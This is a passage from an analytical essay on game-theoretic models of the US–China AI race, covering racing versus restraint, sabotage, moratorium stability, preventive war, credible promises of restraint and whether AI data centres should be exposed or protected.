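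When each state compares leading with following, the expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way and cancels out. Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has a 90% chance of being safe and the winner takes everything. Leading is then better than following if the prize is worth more than 1/0.9, or about 1.1. But if a catastrophe would cause each state a loss of 50, deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than (1 + 0.1 × 50)/0.9, or about 6.7. Tan calls the range between these two figures the suicide region. When the prize falls in this range, a state deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects to lose more by letting its rival go first. Doubling the loss from catastrophe raises the upper figure to 12.2 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so greater danger widens the region without making either state more careful.

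In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits is safe. Only a state that attacks risks the war that follows a failed first strike, so the more destructive that war would be, the less attractive attacking becomes.

The catastrophe does affect the decision if each state thinks its own system is safer, but it encourages them to race. A government that thinks its own system is 90% safe and its rival's only 80% safe has a further reason to go first, worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 in the example above. Tan calls this the saviour premium. An accident that frightened both governments might therefore speed up the race, because each would be more anxious to keep the technology out of the other's hands.

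Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the leader post a large deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from a catastrophe to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two states combined, and Tan admits that nobody could post that much against global ruin. The other is to share the prize. In the example, the state that came second would have to receive about 45% of it, and an equal split would remove any gain from being first.

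The cancellation depends on how Tan's model defines following, which is that a state sees its rival deploying the same risky system at that moment. The comparison leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while this model takes the race as given. Tan also expects states to weigh the catastrophe again if monitoring shows that the rival is far from being able to deploy, although the pressure to sprint would return as the rival caught up.

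### A worked example

A small illustrative game with invented numbers can produce both results. Two states, A and B, each get 0 if both hold back. The winner of a race gets *W* = 10 and the loser gets −*L*, where *L* = 10. Any race, whether one state runs or both do, has a probability *c* = 0.1 of ending in catastrophe, in which case each state gets −*D*. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win.

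| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −9 − 0.1*D*, 9 − 0.1*D* |
| **A races** | 9 − 0.1*D*, −9 − 0.1*D* | −0.1*D*, −0.1*D* |

If A expects B to hold back, A compares 0 with 9 − 0.1*D*. Restraint is at least as good when *cD* ≥ (1 − *c*)*W*, which here means *D* ≥ 90. This is Abraham and colleagues' result that restraint becomes an equilibrium once the risk outweighs the advantage of being first.

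If A expects B to race, A gets −0.1*D* by racing and −9 − 0.1*D* by holding back. Racing is better by 9, however large *D* is. This is Tan's result. Fear of catastrophe can stop a state from starting a race, but not from joining one it expects to happen anyway.

The same table shows how much trust restraint requires. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is better for A when *p* is greater than 90/*D*. With *D* at 100, A must be 90% confident that B will hold back, even though restraint is already an equilibrium. With *D* at 190, A must be about 47% confident. *D* would have to be 810, or 81 times the value of winning, to lower the threshold to the one ninth in Katzke and Futerman's game. That ratio may seem modest to someone who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, but a government that regards defeat by its rival as nearly as bad as extinction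 would not accept it.

The cancellation depends mainly on the assumption that a second racer adds no risk. If one racer brings a 10% chance of catastrophe and two bring 20%, A's gain from joining the race becomes 9 − 0.1*D*, the same as its gain from starting one. Once *D* is above 90, A does best to hold back whatever B does, and the equilibrium in which both race disappears. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility as an extension of their model. It seems at least as realistic as the original assumption, since two hurried projects give two chances for something to go wrong, and each pressures the other to cut corners.

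### Adding sabotage

Now let *D* be 50, which is too low for fear of catastrophe to prevent a race. If A races alone, it gains 9 − 5 = 4 and B loses 9 + 5 = 14. Suppose B is too far behind to race but can sabotage A's project once it sees A racing. The sabotage succeeds with probability *s* = 0.6. If it succeeds, the race ends and both states' payoffs return to 0.

B's threat is credible if carrying it out leaves B better off than doing nothing. Sabotage gives B a 60% chance of avoiding a loss of 14, so B will go ahead if A's retaliation costs it at most

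*s*[(1 − *c*)*L* + *cD*] = 0.6 × 14 = 8.4.

The threat deters A if racing under attack is worth no more to A than holding back. A still has a 40% chance of keeping its gain of 4, so besides losing the project it must expect to lose at least

(1 − *s*)[(1 − *c*)*W* − *cD*] = 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

If A suffers this loss only when the sabotage succeeds, it has to be larger, at about 2.7.

With these numbers, a wide range of values meets both conditions, but the range narrows quickly if sabotage is unreliable. At a success rate of 20%, B would accept at most 2.8 in retaliation but would have to inflict at least 3.2, so an exchange that hurt both sides equally could not meet both conditions. Doubts about how well sabotage would work therefore affect B's willingness to attack as well as A's willingness to race.

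A larger *D* raises the retaliation B would tolerate and lowers the harm it must inflict. With no risk of catastrophe, B would tolerate only 6 in retaliation and would have to inflict 4. The danger cancels out in Tan's model because neither leading nor following can prevent it, but it matters here because sabotage can. This gives some support to the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would act to disable a threatening project, provided they believe the project might end in disaster and the attack might stop it.

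### When sabotage becomes part of the race

The credibility condition assumed that B could not race. If B can race, sabotage looks less like a way to keep the peace. When A races, B's expected payoff is −5.6 if it sabotages A's project without racing itself, even if A never retaliates. The payoff is −5 if B races without sabotage and 0.4 if it does both, because sabotage then improves B's own chance of winning.

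A can reason in the same way. If both states race and sabotage each other, each expects −3.2, before subtracting anything for carrying out attacks or for the further damage they cause. A state that stopped only its sabotage would get −10.4, and one that stopped only its racing would get −5.6. Neither gains by changing course alone, so racing combined with sabotage is an equilibrium, although both would be better off at 0. Stopping racing would become a better reply only if the attacks did more than 2.4 in extra damage to each racer, a higher threshold than the 1.6 above.

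Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds a similar outcome in a RAND model of the United States and China. The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. MAIM works best if nobody ever has to carry out the threat of sabotage, but in the one-shot version of Root's game, both states sabotage each other.

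Root then adds to the model "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only in the last version, where misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems create risks that accumulate for both countries. Even then, the cooperation is an agreement on non-proliferation, which is narrower than a halt to AI development.

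Sabotage can be dominant only if the attacker expects to gain more from it than it would lose through retaliation. In the example, B gains 5.4 by sabotaging a rival that does not sabotage it, so an expected loss above 5.4 would make that attack a mistake. Between two nuclear powers, the expected loss might be very large for an open attack and fairly small for a covert one. Abecassis was puzzled by the lack of known sabotage so far. It may mean that both governments think the expected loss is too large or the stakes are still too low, though a successful covert campaign might not become known.

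### Unequal rivals and a moratorium

Most of these models treat the two states as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one of them a lead. A frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race to superintelligence or to pause. A state that races improves its chance of winning but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1. Losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes all, and more if the winner's advantage is smaller. A catastrophe harms both states equally, and that harm can be many times the value of winning.

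Four situations can result. Both states pause in the first and race in the second. In the third, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of trust, either outcome is stable and each state does what it expects the other to do. In the fourth, subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because the pause gives it a better chance of winning.

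When the two states are equally capable, their formulas give the following thresholds for the cost of a catastrophe, measured in safe victories.

| Conditions | A mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best even if the rival races above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

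Between the two thresholds in each row, the outcome depends on trust. More uncertainty helps because it weakens the link between cutting corners and winning. The uncertainty variable measures how unpredictable the winner is, because one of the states always wins in the equations. Roussel and colleagues instead describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

A clear lead makes a pause safer if the laggard is frightened enough of a catastrophe, but gives the laggard a reason to race if it is only moderately worried. Suppose a frontrunner in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.4 and 3.6 times, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6 times, both pause without needing to trust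 each other, because the frontrunner will pause in any case and the laggard then gains nothing by racing. Equal rivals would still need to trust each other at that point.

In this model, pausing can be the best reply to a racing rival because a state that pauses may still win, and its win would be safe. In the first row of the table, where the two states are equal, a pausing state beats a racing rival 18% of the time. But a state under a moratorium has stopped developing superintelligence, so it should have no chance of getting there first, and without that chance the second column of thresholds disappears. The model therefore describes careful development better than a complete halt. It gives good reason to think that self-interested states might slow down together, but much less reason to think that one would stop while the other continued.

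Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more costly. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and a decision by 11 countries and the European Union to set up a network of AI safety institutes. Most of this shows what researchers and the public think. The executive order is better evidence of a government's view, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues themselves accept that competition still dominates.

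### Repetition, time and secrecy

States set budgets every year and react to each other. In many games, such repetition makes cooperation easier because each player can punish the other later. AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the two countries choose their pace in every round. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and if it does not arrive, the countries receive smaller returns from ordinary AI progress.

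When countries must stick to one pace throughout, restraint can be stable even if the prize outweighs the risk, as long as mutual caution brings better returns before AGI arrives. In the earlier case, accelerating alone gains a country 30, so a shared cost of 12 leaves an advantage of 18. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if a country earns at least 2 more per round when both are cautious than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 18 more. An agreement that had held for years could therefore break down if governments came to think AGI was close, even if neither side's aims had changed. The condition is hard to meet even when AGI is far off, because a country that accelerated alone would probably have better products to sell in the meantime.

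Punishment makes restraint easier to sustain. If both countries agree to the baseline pace and switch permanently to acceleration as soon as either cheats, a country that cheats gains an advantage in the race only if AGI arrives before the other responds. When AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any one round, restraint can last if both countries do better per round under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration. But this works only if each country can see the other cheating. Repetition does not favour restraint in itself, since in Root's model repeated play makes the rivalry worse.

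Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines how long a country would have to respond if another cheated on an agreement to pause frontier AI. Two countries decide whether to join, and each may secretly continue development. Monitoring costs money, and a country that detects a secret advance in time restarts its own development. Cooperation is possible when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in this model too.

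A pause becomes less stable over time because computing power keeps growing, so a secret project would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the follower starts six months behind. Catching up with a paused leader would take it 12 months at the start of the agreement, but only about 5.7 months two years later. The agreement holds only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months, a condition that fails after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

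All of these figures are far short of five years, the length of the pause in Gan's test case, a plan by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The exact months mean little because they depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates, but the direction of the result is more reliable, and Barnett and Scher make a similar point about breakout time. An agreement that froze the number of chips as well as the models would lengthen these periods. Sabotage might also help by delaying a secret project while the other country caught up, but Gan's game does not include it.

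### Changing the assumptions

Restraint in the worked example depends on other assumptions that several of the models share, the most important being winner-takes-all stakes. If winning were worth 5 instead of 10, and losing cost 5, restraint would be an equilibrium whenever *D* is at least 45. In the sabotage example, where *D* is 50, A would not want to race alone in the first place. The earlier arguments against the idea that a lead brings dominance are therefore also reasons to think restraint would be easier than these models imply. Lower stakes would not remove the pressure to join a race, however, because racing would still be the better reply to racing, by 4.5.

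The states may also fear catastrophe to different degrees. Let *D* be 100 for A and 60 for B. A would hold back if it trusted B, but B gains 3 by racing alone. B therefore races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too, so the less worried government determines the outcome for both.

The result is the same if B is as worried as A but A doesn't know it. With *D* at 100 for both, A will race if it thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that B will. B will then race in reply, and an agreement that both wanted will fail. The models of Abraham and colleagues, Tan, and Roussel and colleagues all leave out such private information about payoffs. Signalling models such as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cover how a government could try to reveal its intentions by making sacrifices that an aggressive one would refuse to make. Models of bargaining under shifting power cover promises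 that a state may later have reason to break.

Trust is harder to sustain with more players. When *D* is 100, 95% confidence that B will hold back is enough for A to hold back too. But if A has four rivals and is 95% confident of each independently, the chance that all four hold back is only about 81%, and A should race. Tan points out that the catastrophe also cancels out when there are many players. More players also complicate sabotage, because every state that fears the leader's project benefits if someone disables it, but only the attacker faces retaliation. Each would therefore prefer another to do it. A state that thought it could escape blame would be more willing to act, and models of blame cover the case where the victim cannot tell which rival was responsible.

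Finally, each state contains several players with different interests. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces elections every four years, and that short-term politics may work against the country's long-term interest. The companies building the systems have their own reasons to race, since they receive much of the benefit and suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. A government could therefore have trouble imposing restraint at home even when restraint is in its interest.

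## Preventive attack and promises not to dominate

War destroys lives and wealth that the two sides could have divided between them, so there is almost always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3, so any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

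One of Fearon's two main explanations is that states have private information about their own strength and reasons to bluff or keep quiet about it. If a secret weapon raises A's chance of winning to 85%, A will refuse anything less than 0.75, while B, which still believes the chance is 60%, will concede no more than 0.7. A could correct B's estimate by revealing the weapon, but B might then learn to counter it. B also cannot rely on A's word, because a weaker A would make the same claim.

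The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it grows stronger. This can cause a war even when both sides agree on every fact. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make concessions at each stage that keep the other from fighting, but if the shift is abrupt, nothing it can concede now will make up for what the other state will lose later.

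Measures that ease one of these problems can make the other worse. In a work written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger in the AI race is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Openness would reduce private information, but speed would make the shift in power more abrupt, which by Powell's reasoning makes war more likely.

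### A declining state's choice

A simple two-period model shows when a preventive attack is worthwhile. In each period, a declining state and a rising state divide something worth 1. The declining state would win a war with probability *p*₁ in the first period and *p*₂ in the second, and the winner takes everything from then on. War in either period lowers the declining state's payoff by *c*.

If the declining state attacks now, it expects 2*p*₁ − *c*. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most 1 today. Tomorrow the rising state will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is *p*₂ − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *p*₂ − *c*. The cost of war appears in both figures and cancels out, so the declining state attacks, even if its rival offers it everything today, when

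2*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 1.

With *p*₁ at 0.6 and *c* at 0.05, attacking now is worth 1.15 to the declining state. If *p*₂ is 0.1, waiting is worth at most 1.05, so it attacks. If *p*₂ is 0.3, waiting is worth up to 1.25 and the two can avoid war, but only if the rising state concedes at least 0.9 of what they are disputing today. A rising state that did not realize how frightened its rival was might offer far less.

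Both states would still be better off without the war in the first case. If they split the prize 60:40 in both periods, the declining state would get 1.2 and the rising state 0.8. War gives them 1.15 and 0.75, assuming the rising state also loses 0.05 from the fighting. But in the second period the rising state could keep all but 0.05 of the prize, and the declining state would do no better by fighting. The declining state knows this in advance, so it does not believe the promise of a 60:40 split.

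Doubt about the future makes an attack less attractive. Suppose the declining state thinks its chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.1 with probability *q*, and will otherwise stay the same. Its expected chance of winning later is 0.6 − 0.5*q*, and it attacks now only if *q* > 0.8. Wildeford and Delaney think a government would need certainty about the shift before attacking, and in this example that means being more than 80% confident that it was coming.

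The condition can never hold if *p*₁ is one half or less. In this model, a state that would probably lose a war today has no reason to start one, however steep its decline, because its rival can always offer it enough to keep the peace. The cost of war cancels out of the condition only if the declining state would still be willing to fight later. If war costs more than *p*₂, the declining state will get nothing in the second period, so it attacks now only if 2*p*₁ − *c* exceeds 1. With *p*₁ at 0.6, a war that costs more than 0.2 is never worthwhile.

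All of this assumes that a war settles the matter permanently. Abecassis expects attacks on AI projects only to delay them, which is worth less to the attacker than a victory.

### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether AGI could create pressure for preventive war. RAND later published this working paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash leave technical forecasts to others and consider the political consequences if rapid progress continued. They develop a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and consider three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI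 than to stop a rival from gaining one.

This reverses the usual picture, in which a frightened laggard attacks the leader. The two-period model suggests why the reversal may be right. A state that is evenly matched with its rival, and expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 once the rival has AGI, does not attack, because 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 is 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. A state that already has AGI, and expects its chance to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 once the rival catches up, does attack, because 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 is 1.3, even though its power declines by the same amount. It would attack even if it were unsure that the decline was coming, as long as it put the probability above 25%.

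A monopolist would also know more, because it would have seen what AGI can do, while a laggard would have to start a war based on a forecast. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

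The laggard has other options. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow quickly after American companies do the pioneering work. He also agrees that a state with AGI might attack to protect its advantage.

The United States held the one well-known monopoly on a revolutionary weapon, as the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It did not attack the Soviet Union to keep that monopoly, although some prominent people wanted it to use or threaten force. The model's case for attack also depends on the figure of 0.9, which means that AGI would let its owner defeat a rival with bearable losses. Whether that is true against a nuclear-armed rival is disputed.

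The risk of a preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI, so their advisers must decide how much to tell them. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how much powerful AI could change the world, or to say little and hope that the technology brings stability when it arrives. Telling them could give them more reason to attack. But leaders who first learned of the danger during a crisis would have no time to consider alternatives to attacking.

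### Would AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Fearon's 2025 essay, a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would shift power enough to justify an attack. He argues that nobody could test a disarming first strike and, following Schelling, emphasizes that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AGI made a country enormously rich, that country still couldn't safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

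Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

AGI could change this only if it made possible either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A cyberattack on an enemy's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also find ways around missile defences. Russia seems to have developed a nuclear-powered torpedo partly because it was worried about American defences. Even a superintelligence could not predict an attack route that a general chose by tossing a coin in private, and armies would still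 need time to build and adopt the weapons it designed.

Fearon makes an exception for highly effective mind control, which would cause problems far beyond nuclear strategy. He also objects to arguing as if AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit. If people took such arguments seriously, he writes, the only rational response would be to destroy work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

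In terms of the two-period model, Fearon argues that a rival's AGI would not reduce *p*₂ much where a state's survival is concerned, and that *c* would still be ruinous. Either condition would be enough to prevent an attack. A state with a 60% chance of victory now would refuse any war that cost it more than a fifth of the prize.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote another chapter of the same collection, sees more danger. He warns that a state that believed its rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear forces might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". Mueller likewise thinks stability depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. Fearon agrees that if AGI made a first strike even slightly more promising, the threatened state would take countermeasures, some of them dangerous, and that in an intense crisis each side might fear the other was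 about to strike. But he thinks a planned attack in peacetime is much less likely, because few leaders would see enough advantage in it to accept the risk.

Fearon's argument is also mainly about invasion, and governments have other fears. He allows that AGI could help a state seize or hold territory that its opponent does not consider vital, and that it could make propaganda and political subversion more effective. He expects such subversion to cause distrust and division, without giving anyone control over what people think. A ruling party that feared unrest at home might find that threatening enough. Neither danger would obviously be worth a nuclear war, so Fearon's reasoning remains a strong argument against openly attacking a nuclear power. It is a weaker argument against covert sabotage, because the attacker hopes to avoid such a war.

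### Promising restraint

If rivals might attack because they don't believe the leading state's promise not to dominate them, that state could try to make its promise credible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States might commit itself not to threaten other states' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They think this would be in its own interest, since a preventive war would be terrible for the United States even if it won. The country showed similar restraint at times during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war. Mazarr similarly prefers restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of attack.

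Patell and Guest model the problem as a game. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal that lowers its own payoff, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, the rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it, and an aggressive United States would gain 100 from doing so. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is more than 20%.

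The signal can involve four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does it depend on keeping the promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Mobilizing troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the state recovers some or all of it by keeping the promise | A deposit held by a third party |

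A state cannot demonstrate restraint through sunk costs in this game. A restrained United States would give up at most 20 to avoid a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because it would avoid the war and gain 100 from domination. An aggressive state would therefore copy any gesture that a restrained state would be willing to make, and its rival would learn nothing from it. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

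Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they penalize domination itself. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100, even an aggressive United States will keep it. The promise can therefore succeed without the rival learning anything about American intentions.

It is hard to make the penalty large enough to restrain a future United States that is far more powerful than today's. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Other countries usually enforce promises by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state may no longer need their cooperation. A financial penalty that is huge today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI.

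Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. Elections bring in new leaders, and leaders who seem restrained may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. With the numbers above, a rival that fully trusted the current administration would still attack if it saw more than a 20% chance that a later one would turn aggressive, unless the penalty was large enough to restrain that administration too.

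These problems are worst when the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. In practice, the rival would have several doubts. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 50% chance that such an advantage was possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if it was possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to dominate China. The overall chance of domination would be 12.5%, which is below the 20% at which they would attack. If their fears were growing, a modest increase in trust could keep their estimate below 20%. The promise not to dominate might not have to last forever, because China might expect to catch up. The model also assumes that an attack always removes the threat. If an attack worked only half the time, China would attack only if it put the chance of domination above 40%.

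A promise of restraint is therefore more useful than the sunk-cost result suggests, though mainly as a supplement to other reasons for holding back. Rivals are least likely to believe the promise when they are most afraid, which is also when the leader most needs them to believe it.

### Making domination impossible

A more ambitious approach is to remove the option of domination in advance, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. The United States could build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons, or that refuse to use those abilities even when the government asks. A rival that was certain of the guarantee would have no reason to fear American intentions.

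Developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably refuse tasks such as designing weapons, and a rival would find it very hard to check that they had done so. The rival would need to inspect the systems it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. If it instead passed its limits on to every later generation, developers might be unable to correct a dangerous mistake, and a government could use the same method to lock in bad principles.

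Patell and Guest also consider ways to make the penalty for domination large and automatic. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise not to dominate, the host country could seize or destroy them. A patient aggressor could wait to get an ordinary deposit back before breaking its promise, and this arrangement solves that problem. But an aggressor strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to take back the chips.

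Other possibilities include weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and systems that disable important American assets if the United States strikes first. Both would need an attack detector that neither side could fool. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, since UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Patell and Guest themselves think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

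More practical measures would combine diplomacy with changes inside the American government. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action, including attacks that involved no American troops and were over within days. No single measure would be enough, but Patell and Guest think several together might be. Some could backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons designed by AI, foreign governments might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

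### Anthropic's training delay

A recent decision by Anthropic, an American AI developer, offers a small test of these ideas. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Anthropic did this mainly to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

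A foreign government might wonder whether Anthropic's six-week delay showed American restraint. In Patell and Guest's terms, the delay is a sunk cost, because Anthropic has lost the time whatever it or the US government does later. A company or country that hoped to dominate others could therefore have accepted the same delay.

The size of the sacrifice is also hard to measure. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about a ninth to a quarter of that lead over China. But research continues during the delay, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this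 is slightly too low. Investors did not seem alarmed. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though other news may have contributed.

Outsiders cannot easily check the claim either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a normal gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. That possibility constrains Anthropic somewhat, because it would lose trust if someone caught it cheating. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access similar to its employees', which could make the claim easier to check. But the loss of trust would follow from a lie about Anthropic's training schedule, not from the US government later using AI to dominate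 another country.

Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the developer of a champion Go-playing program, as an extension of American power. Chinese leaders could reasonably view Anthropic's models the same way and still not take the company's caution as evidence of American restraint, because its decisions do not bind the president, the Pentagon or its competitors.

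Amodei's own argument makes the delay even less reassuring to China. He opposes stopping AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also supports three bills intended to slow or restrain China. Better protection against theft would also help the United States keep its lead.

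Beijing had already rejected Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in September. China's foreign ministry called its warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes an editorial in the state-backed Global Times that described the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Some Chinese observers also suspect commercial motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before it called for a slowdown in June.

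The delay therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the United States would use AI to dominate other countries. It is slightly better evidence about the separate fear that an American developer will lose control of its AI, because it suggests that at least one American developer will give up some time for safety.

Lifland recommends a much stronger step. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, even a full pause would not prove good intentions, since an aggressive state might accept one to avoid a war. But China could catch up during the pause, which would reduce the shift in power that makes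 a preventive attack tempting. China would also have a reason to join, because the United States would start again if China refused.

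## Whether AI facilities should be exposed or protected

A state that doubts its rival's promises may want to remain able to stop the rival by force, which it can do only while the rival's AI projects are open to attack. Supporters of MAIM therefore want states to leave their projects exposed. Several strategists at RAND want states to protect their projects, because a state that can survive an attack has less reason to panic in a crisis. Both camps draw on the Cold War to support their arguments.

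### The argument for exposure

The precedent for exposure is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against incoming missiles. Each had reason to fear that the other, once shielded, would strike first and rely on the shield to stop the missiles that survived. Giving up most of their defences left both countries' cities exposed to retaliation, so each had less reason to fear a first strike.

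*Superintelligence Strategy* applies the same reasoning to AI. A government that fortifies its largest data centres may appear to be preparing a bid for dominance, and even rumours of fortification could frighten its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose formal understandings not to fortify. They also recommend that states build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger a city.

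They think fortification is impractical in any case. No defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer there would be difficult, as would making room for ten times as many chips later. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach the machines. But these figures are for one enormous bunker, and cheaper protection, such as spare capacity at other sites, might be enough to thwart an attack.

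Mueller (in Kreps and colleagues) doubts that the United States could make itself vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because its AI sector is large, has a lot of duplication and is mostly privately owned. Exposure reassures a rival only if the rival believes an attack could do enough damage to prevent bad behaviour. Nuclear exposure met that condition because missile defence is very hard and a few warheads can do enormous harm.

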